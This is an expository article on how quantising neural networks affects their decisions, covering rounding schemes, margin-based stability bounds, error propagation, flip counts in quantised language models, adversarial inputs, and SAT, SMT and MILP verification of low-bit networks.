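# Counterexample-guided quantisation of neural networks, and what quantisation does to accuracy and safety

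## How quantisation works and why it changes decisions near a boundary

Quantisation means storing and running a neural network with fewer bits per number than it had in training. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by a table of learned numbers called weights, adds constants called biases, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. The most common of these functions, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. Training usually uses 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the network in that form is called the full-precision network. The low-bit copy is called the quantised network, and it is often the version that runs in phones, cars and data centres.

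Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory by a factor of four and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of sixteen, according to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), an introduction from the research arm of the chip maker Qualcomm. But it also slightly changes almost every weight, so the quantised network is, strictly, a different function. The original and quantised networks give the same answer on most inputs, and an input on which they differ is called a disagreement.

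The usual check on a quantised copy of a network is its average accuracy on a test set. A more demanding approach uses a verifier, a program that either proves a property for every input in a region or looks for an input that breaks it. Counterexample-guided quantisation uses the inputs that the verifier finds to choose bit widths or repair the network. Both approaches address whether what has been tested or proved about the full-precision network still holds for the quantised copy that runs.

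### Rounding to a grid

Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, a tool for bounding quantisation error, call symmetric uniform quantisation the most common scheme. It replaces each weight w by a whole number q times a fixed step s, the scale factor. With b bits, q can run from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1. To set the step, take the largest absolute weight among those that will share it (often a whole layer) and divide by the largest positive whole number available:

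s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Then divide each weight by s, round to the nearest whole number, and clip anything that falls outside the range to the nearest end of it:

q = clip(round(w / s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1)

The network stores q. Multiplying back gives ŵ = s·q, which approximates w but rarely equals it.

Rounding moves a weight by at most s/2. Clipping can move it further, but with the step above no weight needs clipping. Engineers sometimes choose a smaller step, which clips a few outlying weights but gives all the others a finer grid. An asymmetric variant adds a whole-number offset, called the zero point, so that the grid need not be centred on zero.

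Conventions for the step vary. *Q-Rater* (2021), a method for choosing how to round, uses the formula above. *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference* (2021) also describes a "full range" version, 2·max|w| / (2^b − 1), which spreads the grid over all the available whole numbers. The two steps differ by less than half a per cent at 8 bits, but at 3 bits the choice between them can change where the boundary ends up.

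### Two weights in three bits

Consider a classifier with two inputs, x1 and x2, that picks class A when 0.45·x1 − 0.60·x2 is positive and class B otherwise. Its decision boundary, where the choice switches, is the line x2 = 0.75·x1.

Three bits can represent the whole numbers from −4 to 3, and the scale factor is 0.60/3 = 0.2. The weight −0.60 is exactly −3 steps of 0.2, so it does not change. The weight 0.45 is 2.25 steps, which rounds to 2, so it becomes 0.40. The boundary tilts to x2 = 0.667·x1.

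At the input (1, 0.7), the score goes from 0.45 − 0.42 = +0.03 to 0.40 − 0.42 = −0.02, and the class changes from A to B. At (1, 0.3), the score drops by the same 0.05, from 0.27 to 0.22, but the class stays A. The inputs that change class lie in the thin triangle between the old line and the new one. If inputs were spread evenly over the unit square, the share that changes class would equal the triangle's area, (0.75 − 0.667)/2, or about 4.2%. Real data are not spread evenly, so the share can range from zero, when no inputs fall in the triangle, to nearly 100%, when almost all of them do.

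Under the full-range convention the step would be 1.20/7, about 0.171. The weights would round to 3 and −4 steps (the second is exactly −3.5, a tie that the usual rules round to −4), and the boundary would stay at x2 = 0.75·x1, because 3/4 happens to be the original ratio. Two teams using different conventions could therefore both report "3 bits" and ship different classifiers.

### What to round, and when

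The example rounds only the weights. Weight-only quantisation saves memory but not necessarily computation. For example, in *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement*, Matos, de Lima Filho and colleagues store the weights in few bits, but convert them back to floating point when the network runs and do every calculation in that format.

Full quantisation rounds the activations as well, so that the hardware can multiply and add whole numbers. The hardware sums the products in a wider register, typically of 32 bits, and converts the result back to 8 bits before the next layer uses it. Each conversion adds an error that depends on the input. If the classifier above also stores its inputs in 3 unsigned bits, in steps of 1/7, then 0.7 becomes 0.714 and the score at (1, 0.7) falls further, from −0.020 to −0.029. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example for a tiny network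 with one hidden layer. Over a region of nine inputs, the largest output error is 0.044 when only the weights are in 4 bits and 0.067 when the activations are too.

Accuracy also depends on when the rounding happens. Post-training quantisation rounds a finished network, using little or no data. Nagel and colleagues report that this usually keeps accuracy close to that of the full-precision network at 8 bits. Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding during training or fine-tuning so that the weights adapt to it. This takes more compute but better preserves accuracy at lower bit widths.

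Whether quantisation-aware training also preserves decisions depends on which network the quantised copy is compared with. In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that it produced fewer disagreements than the other training strategies they tried, but their reference was the network that came out of that training. In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiseleva (2026) fine-tuned a fixed full-precision network with simulated 4-bit rounding and compared the result with the original network. On a subset of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, 16.7% of the test decisions had changed. Someone who has already validated a particular full-precision network needs the second comparison, which shows that retraining can take the copy further from the original while maintaining its accuracy.

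### The margin rule

Most classifiers give every class a score and pick the highest. The margin m is the winner's lead over the runner-up. Suppose that on some input quantisation moves no class score by more than δ. The winner then loses at most δ and any rival gains at most δ, so the new lead is at least

(winner − δ) − (runner-up + δ) = m − 2δ

Quantisation therefore cannot change the network's decision when the margin is above 2δ. Kiseleva states this rule for correctly classified inputs, but the same argument applies whichever class scores highest.

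The two-weight classifier fits this form if 0.45·x1 is the score of class A and 0.60·x2 the score of class B. On the unit square, A's score moves by at most 0.05, so δ = 0.05 and every input with a margin above 0.10 is safe. These inputs cover about 68% of the square. Most of the remaining 32% is also stable, since only inputs covering 4.2% of the square change class. The rule can show that a decision is stable, but not that it will change. It is loose here because it assumes that both scores move by the full δ in opposite directions, while B's score does not move.

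Kiseleva also converts shifts in score into distances in the input space by dividing a score difference by the length of its gradient, which measures how steeply the difference changes as the input moves. In the example, the gradient has length 0.75. The point (1, 0.7) is 0.03/0.75 = 0.04 from the old boundary, and the drop of 0.05 in its score corresponds to a boundary shift of about 0.067, so the boundary moves past the point. The point (1, 0.3) is 0.36 from the old boundary. The same rounding error moves the boundary further where the gradient is small, so flat regions of the score are more fragile.

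Measurements confirm that changed decisions are concentrated near the boundary. Kiseleva ranked the test images of the CIFAR-10 subset by their full-precision margin. After 6-bit weight-only rounding, 3.4% of all decisions had changed, compared with 16.9% in the fifth with the smallest margins, so almost all the changes were in that fifth. Hu and colleagues, working with eight network architectures on image and text data, trained a simple classifier to identify inputs on which the full-precision and quantised networks disagreed. The gap between the two highest class probabilities was the best signal they tried. Its score ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so in some settings a small gap only weakly predicted disagreement.

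Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, put a probability on it. They studied reward models, networks that score a language model's answers so that a training or selection procedure can prefer one answer to another. If quantisation adds bell-shaped random noise with standard deviation σ to the difference between two scores, a comparison with margin m flips with probability

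Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a margin of zero that is a coin toss; at σ it is 16%, and at 2σ about 2%. Across 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit quantiser, between 89% and 100% of the changed decisions had a margin below 2σ. The same study also tried judges of another kind, language models that give a verdict of "A" or "B" on a pair of answers. In some of these, decisions flipped at three to five σ, where the formula predicts almost none. A typical shift, in other words, is not a bound. The margin rule needs a δ that really does cover the input in question, and if the claim is about a whole region, every input in it.

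### How errors pass through the layers

For a single layer, such a δ is easy to find. If the layer has n inputs, each at most M in absolute value, and quantisation changes each weight by at most s/2, then each output changes by at most n·M·s/2.

With several layers the errors compound. Let h be the activations that the full-precision network feeds into some layer with weights W, and h + e what the quantised network feeds into its version, with weights Ŵ. The outputs differ by

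Ŵ(h + e) − Wh = Ŵe + (Ŵ − W)h

The term Ŵe is the inherited error, multiplied by this layer's weights. The term (Ŵ − W)h is the new error that the layer's own rounding adds. A ReLU cannot enlarge a difference, so the sum passes on to the next layer at no more than full size and goes through the same treatment there. Write ε for the new error of a layer and K for the most by which a layer can magnify a difference. With three layers the final error is at most

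ε₁·K₂·K₃ + ε₂·K₃ + ε₃

If each of three layers adds an error of 0.05 and can double the error it receives, the total error δ is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35, seven times the error of one layer. The margin needed for safety grows from 0.10 to 0.70. If each layer instead halves the error it receives, δ is below 0.09 and would stay under 0.10 at any depth.

Language models cannot rely on later blocks to shrink the error, at least in the worst case. They consist of residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input, so any error in the input is also carried forward. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) proves a bound in which each later block can multiply the error by up to 1 + K, a factor that is never below one. In a model of 64 blocks, a K of only 0.1 would let the first block's error grow about 400-fold.

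Trained models come nowhere near this. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 64 blocks, to a 4-bit format and measured how far the activations differed from the full-precision ones after each block. They did the same with a randomly initialised copy, whose weights had almost exactly the same rounding error, and its final difference was 5.5 times larger. In the trained model, the new error from each block tends to oppose the error it inherits. Over the first 48 blocks, this cancelled about half of what the new errors would otherwise have added to the total squared error. When they artificially removed the cancellation in blocks 17 to 48, the final relative error nearly tripled.

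Model size also seems to matter. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the smaller Qwen3 models amplify inherited error in their middle layers, while the larger ones pass it on roughly unchanged or slightly reduced.

So the worst-case bound predicts average damage poorly. That does not justify dropping it, because the cancellation is an average over ordinary text, and no one has shown that it holds for every input. The cancellation also does not prevent changes where the top tokens have nearly equal scores. In the quantised Qwen3-32B, the most likely next token still changed at between 8% and 13% of positions, depending on the text.

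### Verifiers and counterexamples

A verifier tries to prove that a network satisfies a property for every input in a region. The property consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then meet. One such property is local robustness, which requires every input within a given distance of a sample to receive the same class as the sample. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of an image c and the requirement that every image whose pixels all lie within 0.1 of those of c receives the same class as c. A counterexample is a specific input that violates the property, here an image within the permitted distance that receives a different class. Properties can also relate two networks, for instance by requiring a network and its quantised copy to choose the same class for every input in a region.

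Suppose the two-weight classifier is given the sample (1, 0.65), and each coordinate can vary by up to 0.05. The full-precision score at the sample is 0.06 and the quantised score is 0.01, so both networks pick A and an ordinary test would show no change. Both scores are lowest at the corner (0.95, 0.70). The full-precision score there is 0.0075, which is still positive, so the full-precision network is locally robust. The quantised score there is 0.38 − 0.42 = −0.04, so the corner is a counterexample to the quantised network's robustness. A proof that the full-precision network is robust therefore does not carry over to the quantised one.

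With two weights one can check the corners by hand. Larger networks need a solver, and two kinds recur in this field. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula over numbers or bit strings can be satisfied (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories, the theories being the rules of, say, real arithmetic). The trick is to write down the opposite of what one hopes to prove:

0.95 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.05, 0.60 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.70, 0.45·x1 − 0.60·x2 ≤ 0

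No pair of numbers satisfies the whole formula, which proves robustness. Replacing 0.45 with 0.40 gives the formula solutions, each of which is a counterexample.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is optimisation under linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Applied to the same problem, it searches for the lowest score in the region. That score is 0.0075 for the full-precision weights, which proves the property, and −0.04 for the quantised weights, which refutes it. The whole-number variables are needed for larger networks, where a variable that can only be 0 or 1 records whether a ReLU is off or on, and others can represent rounded activations.

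*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it reaches one or the other for any network in finite time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that methods that aim to be both often rely on SMT or MILP. These methods can be slow because the problem is NP-complete, and all known algorithms for it take exponential time in the worst case. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n patterns of on and off, and a solver may have to check a great many of them.

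Methods that need less computation give up completeness. The simplest pushes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Suppose two neurons both copy an input between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the ranges alone give anything from −1 to 1, because they do not record that the two neurons always have the same value. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) explains that if the whole enlarged set of outputs satisfies the property, the network must satisfy it too. If part of the set does not, the result is inconclusive, and a candidate counterexample from that part may be spurious, meaning that it does not break the property when the network runs on it. The verifier can then split the region into smaller pieces and try again, a strategy called branch and bound,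 or use an exact solver.

The rules of the field's annual contest reflect these distinctions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. To check a counterexample, the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. The input must satisfy the property's input conditions exactly. If the output misses the output conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result does not count as evidence against a rival tool that claims a proof. The organisers concede that this is a compromise, because the verdict on an input extremely close to the boundary can still depend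 on the numerical details of how the network runs.

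## From 2015: average accuracy as the test, and what it misses

In the mid-2010s most engineers judged a quantised network by one number, its accuracy on held-out data, meaning labelled examples not used in training. This was reasonable because rounding errors are small and point in all directions, so they largely cancel in a sum of hundreds of products. A network that recognises a cat in poor light also copes already with disturbances much larger than a rounded weight. If this reasoning fails somewhere, the test should show it, because it counts the correct answers that users want.

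Results seemed to support this. Typical benchmarks ran on 1 to 9 bits with an accuracy loss below 1%, according to IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2017). Sometimes the quantised network was more accurate. In *Fixed Point Quantization of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Lin, Talathi and Annapureddy (2016) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier with 8-bit activations and got an error rate of 6.78%, against 6.98% for the floating-point version after the same fine-tuning. They suggest that the noise from quantisation may have acted as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

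### Rounding as noise

The same paper turned the idea of rounding as noise into a method for choosing bit widths. It writes a rounded weight as w + n, where n is the noise, and measures quality by the signal-to-quantisation-noise ratio:

γ = (average of w²) / (average of n²)

Engineers usually quote this ratio in decibels, as 10·log₁₀ γ. One extra bit halves the step, which halves the typical error and quarters its square, so the ratio improves by 10·log₁₀ 4, or about 6 dB. That figure assumes the values are evenly spread. If their distribution is bell-shaped, the gain is nearer 5 dB per bit, and the weights and activations of the actual networks gained only 2 to 4 dB per bit.

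When a noisy weight multiplies a noisy activation, the relative noises add (if one ignores the tiny product of the two). The same holds for a sum of many such products, provided they are independent, and so it carries through the whole network:

1/γ(output) = 1/γ₁ + 1/γ₂ + 1/γ₃ + …

with one term for each set of weights or activations that the engineer rounds. It does not matter where in the network a term arises. The noisiest step dominates the sum. Doubling the depth doubles the sum and costs 3 dB, which one more bit everywhere should roughly buy back. This is a far milder picture than the worst-case bound on error growth, in which each layer can multiply the error it inherits. The difference is that γ compares noise with signal, and a layer that doubles both leaves the ratio alone.

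To get the smallest model for a given output ratio, Lin and colleagues derive a simple rule. If layers i and j have ρᵢ and ρⱼ weights, and each bit is worth κ decibels, their bit widths should differ by

βᵢ − βⱼ = 10·log₁₀(ρⱼ/ρᵢ) / κ

At 3 dB per bit, a layer with twice as many weights gets one bit fewer. In the CIFAR-10 network, the first layer has about 7,000 weights and the last convolutional layer has 1.6 million, so the last gets 8 bits fewer. At tight memory budgets, the rule made the network over 20% smaller at the same error rate. In a larger network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the rule saved less than 1% because most of the weights were in layers it did not cover.

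The theory was less accurate than the results suggest. For one test network, it predicted a ratio of 12.5 dB at the last convolutional layer, where the measured value was 18.0 dB. More seriously, the paper concedes that no "well-formulated relationship" connects the ratio to classification accuracy, and assumes that more noise means more mistakes.

### Layers that need more bits

Quantising layers to the same bit width can affect some much more than others. *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Inference with Floating-point Weights and Fixed-point Activations* (2017) reports that in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, more than 90% of the weights in the third convolutional layer round to zero in a 4-bit fixed-point format. Since each layer feeds the next, that one layer limits the accuracy of the whole network.

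In *Adaptive Quantization for Deep Neural Network*, Zhou, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) therefore measured each layer's sensitivity by comparing noise with the margin m. By the margin rule, the smallest change to the final scores that can alter a decision moves the top two towards each other by m/2 each, so its squared length is m²/2. Random noise has to be much larger to alter a decision, because most random directions barely change the gap between the top two scores.

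To find out how much larger, they added noise to one layer of AlexNet at a time until its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57% to about half that. They then measured the noise that reached the final scores. When the noise was added to any of the first six layers, its average squared length in the scores was about 520 times the average of m²/2. For the seventh and eighth layers, it was 1,300 and 2,000 times. Taking square roots, random noise had to be about 23 to 45 times as large as the smallest harmful change before it halved the accuracy. I know of no better measurement to support the engineers' claim that trained networks tolerate noise, but it also implies that noise that isn't random could do harm at a much smaller size.

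The noise that reaches the scores from layer i shrinks by a factor of four with each extra bit, so it can be written as pᵢ·4^(−bᵢ), where pᵢ comes from one measurement. If tᵢ is the tolerance just described and sᵢ the number of weights, the best allocation makes

pᵢ·4^(−bᵢ) / (tᵢ·sᵢ)

the same for every layer. A layer gets more bits if its noise reaches the output strongly or does more harm there, and fewer if it has many weights. The rule of Lin and colleagues is the special case in which all layers are equally sensitive. At the same accuracy, AlexNet and another classifier, VGG-16, came out 30–40% smaller with the new rule, and two networks with more uniform layers 15–20% smaller.

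### A bound on changed answers

Both methods still aimed at accuracy. Sakr, Kim and Shanbhag (2017), in *Analytical Guarantees on Numerical Precision of Deep Neural Networks*, had the same aim but used the mismatch probability, which is the chance that the quantised network and the original give different answers. Accuracy cannot fall by more than this probability, because the quantised network can only lose a correct answer by changing it.

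The argument is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, the case that *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* (2016) treats. Suppose each weight's rounding error is random and equally likely to fall anywhere between −s/2 and s/2. Its variance is then s²/12. On an input x, the errors of all the weights together give the score a variance of s²·‖x‖²/12, where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. Chebyshev's inequality states that a random quantity strays from its mean by m or more with probability at most its variance divided by m². Only half of those excursions go towards the boundary, so

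P(mismatch at x) ≤ s²·‖x‖² / (24·m²)

For the two-weight classifier from the previous section, with its 3-bit step of 0.2, the bound is 2.5% at (1, 0.3), where the margin is 0.27. At (1, 0.7), where the margin is 0.03, the bound is 276%, which is uninformative. With 8 bits, the bound at (1, 0.7) drops to 0.15%.

In a deep network, the derivatives of the score differences with respect to each weight and activation take the place of x. One forward and one backward pass over the data give all these derivatives, so an engineer can choose bit widths without simulating every combination. *Finite precision deep learning with theoretical guarantees* (Sakr, 2021) reports that the predicted bit widths were within 2 bits of the true minimum, and that individual layers needed from 2 to 10 bits. The slides *Minimum Precision Requirements of Deep Neural Networks* (Shanbhag, Sakr and colleagues, 2020) report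 that the early layers of a plain convolutional network need the most bits, because errors there do the most damage. This contradicts the earlier rule that a layer's position does not matter.

The bound is useful in design, but it does not certify a particular network. It is a probability over hypothetical rounding errors, whereas a deployed network has one fixed set of them. For that network, the decision at (1, 0.3) either changes or does not, and we cannot tell which from the 2.5%. The bound also averages 1/m² over the data, so a few inputs with tiny margins can dominate it.

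### How gains and losses cancel

The loss of accuracy cannot exceed the mismatch, but it can be much smaller. Let L be the share of answers that go from right to wrong, and G the share that go from wrong to right. As *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) explains, accuracy changes by G − L, while the share of answers whose correctness changes is G + L. If 50 answers in 1,000 go from right to wrong and 50 others go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of the answers have changed.

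In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) named these changes "flips" and counted them in language models. They compared 16-bit models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with copies quantised by six schemes, using seven standard tests. Accuracy changed by 0–2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only the scheme with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations produced almost no flips.

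Newer models behave the same way. The table gives figures for Llama-3.1-8B from *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the others using the arithmetic above and Dutta and colleagues' definition of a flip. The number in each format's name is its nominal bit width.

| Format | Accuracy | Flips | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 77.3% | – | – | – |
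| Q8_0 | 77.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Q6_K | 77.7% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Q4_K | 77.1% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Q4_0 | 77.2% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Q2_K | 74.6% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 4.0% |

The 8-bit copy and the two 4-bit copies are too close in accuracy to tell apart, although one of the 4-bit copies has nearly four times as many flips as the 8-bit copy. The losses clearly outnumber the gains only at 2 bits.

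The balance between the two kinds of change is surprising, because a right answer can become wrong in several ways but a wrong one must change to the single correct option. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. When Llama2-70b was right on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the margin averaged 0.76. When it was wrong, the margin averaged 0.43, so its wrong answers change more easily.

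In a smaller model, Llama2-7b, one 4-bit scheme changed 12.8% of the correct MMLU answers and 19.9% of the wrong ones. If the model started with 500 of 1,000 answers right, it would lose 64 of them, and about 100 wrong answers would change. If those 100 moved to the other three options at random, 33 would become right and accuracy would fall by 3.1 points. But the correct option tends to attract more than its share. If 50 became right, accuracy would fall by only 1.4 points, with 114 flips between right and wrong. The other 50 would move from one wrong option to another, and these changes are not counted as flips. Dutta and colleagues found that including them would raise the MMLU count by 43%, close to the 44% in this example.

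The number of bits alone does not predict the damage from quantisation. Two schemes both used 8 bits for weights and activations on the same model, Yi-34b, but one changed 1.6% of its correct MMLU answers and the other changed 36.4%.

Counting flips also makes it easier to detect a change in accuracy. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared five language models at several precisions. No accuracy fell by more than 3.1 points and all the confidence intervals overlapped, so a standard evaluation would have flagged none of them. But when both networks answer the same questions, overlapping intervals are weak evidence that accuracy is unchanged. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 77%, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the networks share the questions and only 4% of the results flip, the standard deviation falls to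 0.6 points, because the questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise.

Average accuracy can also hide large losses on small groups. If accuracy drops by 10 points on a group that makes up 5% of the test data, overall accuracy drops by only half a point. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in networks whose overall accuracy had barely changed. A small subset of examples accounted for a disproportionate share of the errors, and compression amplified existing bias on that subset. Their finding about under-represented features concerns pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them, so it applies less directly to quantisation.

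### Whether a changed answer matters

Someone who only wants the most capable model that fits on a device can reasonably ignore flips that cancel out. But these flips matter when tests of the full-precision network are meant to count for the quantised copy, because each flip is a case where the earlier result no longer holds, and in a chat model the changed answer may be a refusal.

Dutta and colleagues also argue that flips are a sign of worse quality. They gave the models 80 two-part conversation tasks and had GPT-4 grade the replies out of ten. Llama2-70b scored 7.43 at 16 bits and between 6.80 and 7.23 after quantisation. The researchers also read the replies and found that the 4-bit copy ignored instructions and rambled more often. They marked both the 8-bit and 4-bit copies wrong, but not the original, on a question about what happens to a satellite's orbit when it slows down.

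This evidence is suggestive at best. Llama2-13b's score rose from 6.52 to 6.86 under one scheme, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading. The 70b model's six scores all fell, but one of the drops is smaller than that rise and three others exceed it by less than 0.1. The researchers also describe their reading of the replies as subjective, and a flip as only a warning that may or may not show up as visible damage.

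More recent work separates the amount of change from its direction. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) writes the score of a quantised model as

score = reference score + V·(2f − 1)/N

where V is the number of flips among N questions and f the share of them that are gains. At f = ½ the score stays put, however large V is. The study covered quantised copies of two models on coding, mathematics and other tasks, and used KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The divergence from the original consistently predicted V, but it predicted the direction only for some tasks and quality levels. On coding tests it failed to identify the better copy. A large distance from the original is therefore good evidence that behaviour has changed and poor evidence that it has got worse.

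Disagreement may even be useful, and *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) treats it as a possible sign that a small model's answer to a given question is wrong. The idea builds on a finding by Proskurina and colleagues that 4-bit rounding harms confidence most where the full model was already unsure.

Measuring agreement on final answers can still miss changes in the reasons given for them. For medical language models, *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* (2026) reports both accuracy and agreement with the full-precision model. For questions where both models chose the same option, it also checks whether the quantised model's explanation still supports the clinical claims in the original explanation.

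### Inputs chosen to cause a change

All these tests use inputs that nobody chose to cause errors. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered slightly to change the network's decision. The tolerance that Zhou and colleagues measured gives little reassurance about such inputs, because an attacker looks for the one harmful direction that random noise rarely hits.

Rounding can remove a small change in an activation or enlarge it. If activations are measured in grid steps, 0.2 and 0.3 both round to 0, so a change of 0.1 disappears. But 0.45 rounds to 0 and 0.55 rounds to 1, so the same change grows tenfold. The two effects balance on average over evenly spread activations, but an attacker can look for inputs where the change grows.

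Lin, Gan and Han (2019) argued in *Defensive Quantization* that ordinary quantisation makes a classifier easier to attack, and that depth makes this worse. On their account, the layers amplify a small perturbation until it pushes activations across rounding thresholds, and rounding then enlarges it further. Their remedy was to train the network so that its layers do not amplify perturbations.

In other tests, by contrast, quantised classifiers withstood attacks, but some of that robustness was only apparent. A standard attack computes the gradient of the score and moves the input in the direction that lowers the score fastest. Rounding makes the score flat except at sudden jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow.

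The two-weight classifier shows the effect when it also stores its inputs in steps of 1/7. At (1, 0.60) the second input rounds to 4/7, the score is +0.057 and the class is A. The score stays the same until x2 reaches about 0.643, so an attack that follows the gradient has no slope to follow. At (1, 0.65) the input rounds to 5/7, the score is −0.029 and the class is B, while the full-precision classifier still picks A. A gradient attack would therefore make the quantised classifier look more robust than the full-precision one, although it is less robust.

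An attacker can get around this by ignoring the rounding when computing gradients, or by finding a harmful input on the full-precision network and trying it on the quantised copy. A fair test has to include such attacks. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2019) states that quantised networks are not immune to adversarial inputs. Proofs about individual networks show that robustness does not rise steadily with the number of bits. Even a strong attack tries only some of the inputs in a region, so its failure does not rule out a counterexample.

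## From 2018: verifying the low-bit network itself

By 2017 several verifiers could handle small networks with ReLUs. They treated weights and activations as real numbers, but a quantised network rounds after every layer, so its activations change in discrete steps. Researchers therefore began to include the rounding in the formula given to the solver. They started with one-bit networks, which can be expressed in Boolean logic.

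### One-bit networks as logic

In a binarised network, every weight and every activation passed between layers is either −1 or +1. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, translated such networks exactly into Boolean formulas, whose variables are true or false. They then ran a SAT solver, which searches for values that make a formula true.

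The translation works because a one-bit neuron only counts. It multiplies each input by its weight, and the product is +1 if the two match and −1 if they differ. If k of n inputs match, the total is k − (n − k) = 2k − n. The neuron rescales this total and outputs its sign, which depends only on whether k reaches some whole number D. To express the counting in logic, let m(i) be true if input i matches its weight, and let r(i, j) be true if at least j of the first i inputs match. Then

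r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) or (m(i) and r(i − 1, j − 1))

and the output follows from r(n, D). In one of their examples the weights are +1 and −1 and a single match is enough, so the whole neuron becomes "x1 or not x2".

Real networks give much longer formulas. The team trained a network with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons to 95.7% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Across MNIST and two harder variants, the formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. For each of 200 correctly classified images, the solver had five minutes to prove robustness or find a counterexample. When each pixel could change by at most one grey level, the solver settled 180 of the MNIST images. Integer programming settled 130 on the same problem.

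They also tried a search guided by counterexamples, which splits the network after its first block. One solver proposes a pattern of outputs that the block can produce from some permitted image, and a second solver checks whether that pattern leads to a wrong class. If it does not, the second solver extracts the part of the pattern that already rules out a wrong class, and the first never again proposes a pattern containing that part. On MNIST, the guided search cut the average time per settled image from 77 to 34 seconds but settled nine fewer images. On rotated digits, it was faster and settled more images, 197 against 179. The failed proposals only speed up the verifier, and using counterexamples to choose bit widths came later.

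The proofs covered only very small changes. On digits with a photograph in the background, the same search certified 138 of 200 images for changes of one grey level, 21 for changes of three and 4 for changes of five.

Narodytska and colleagues note that Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess independently developed a SAT encoding. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe the main idea of the 2018 version of that encoding. Because each weight has only two possible values, neurons in the same layer often share weights on several inputs, so the formula can count those inputs once for all the neurons that share them. This becomes less effective at higher bit widths, where two neurons rarely share more than one weight. One-bit networks are also uncommon in practice, so most deployed networks needed a different encoding.

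### Multiply, add, shift and clip

In 2020, Giacobbe and colleagues published the first complete method for verifying networks with several bits per number. Their networks use fixed-point arithmetic with a scale factor that is a power of two, 2^(−F), so the hardware can rescale a number by shifting its bits.

A neuron from a worked example by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, shows the steps. It has weights of 9 and −20 and inputs of 10 and 2, all counted in steps of 1/16. The hardware multiplies and adds:

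9·10 − 20·2 = 50

The products are in steps of 1/256, so the hardware shifts the total right by four bits to return to steps of 1/16. In binary, 50 is 110010, and dropping the last four bits leaves 11, or 3. The hardware then adds the bias (zero here) and clips the result to the range 0 to 63. Clipping at zero implements the ReLU. The output is 3/16, or 0.1875, although the exact product of the stored numbers is 50/256, or about 0.195.

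Giacobbe and colleagues write each of these steps as a constraint on bit-vectors, which are fixed-length rows of bits. Every neuron gets three variables: x″ for the weighted sum, x′ for the shifted sum plus the bias, and x for the clipped result. The constraints use the same operations as the hardware, and two nested if-then-else conditions express the clipping. Further constraints limit the inputs to those permitted and require the output to violate the desired property. The solver then checks the formula as in the SMT check of the two-weight classifier, except that its proofs and counterexamples account for all the rounding in the network.

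Such a proof covers only the rounding rule in the formula. The paper describes the shift as rounding towards zero, but an arithmetic shift rounds down. The results can differ only when the total is negative. For example, shifting −5 right by one bit gives −3, while rounding −2.5 towards zero gives −2. If the device rounded differently from the formula, the proof would apply to a slightly different network from the one on the device.

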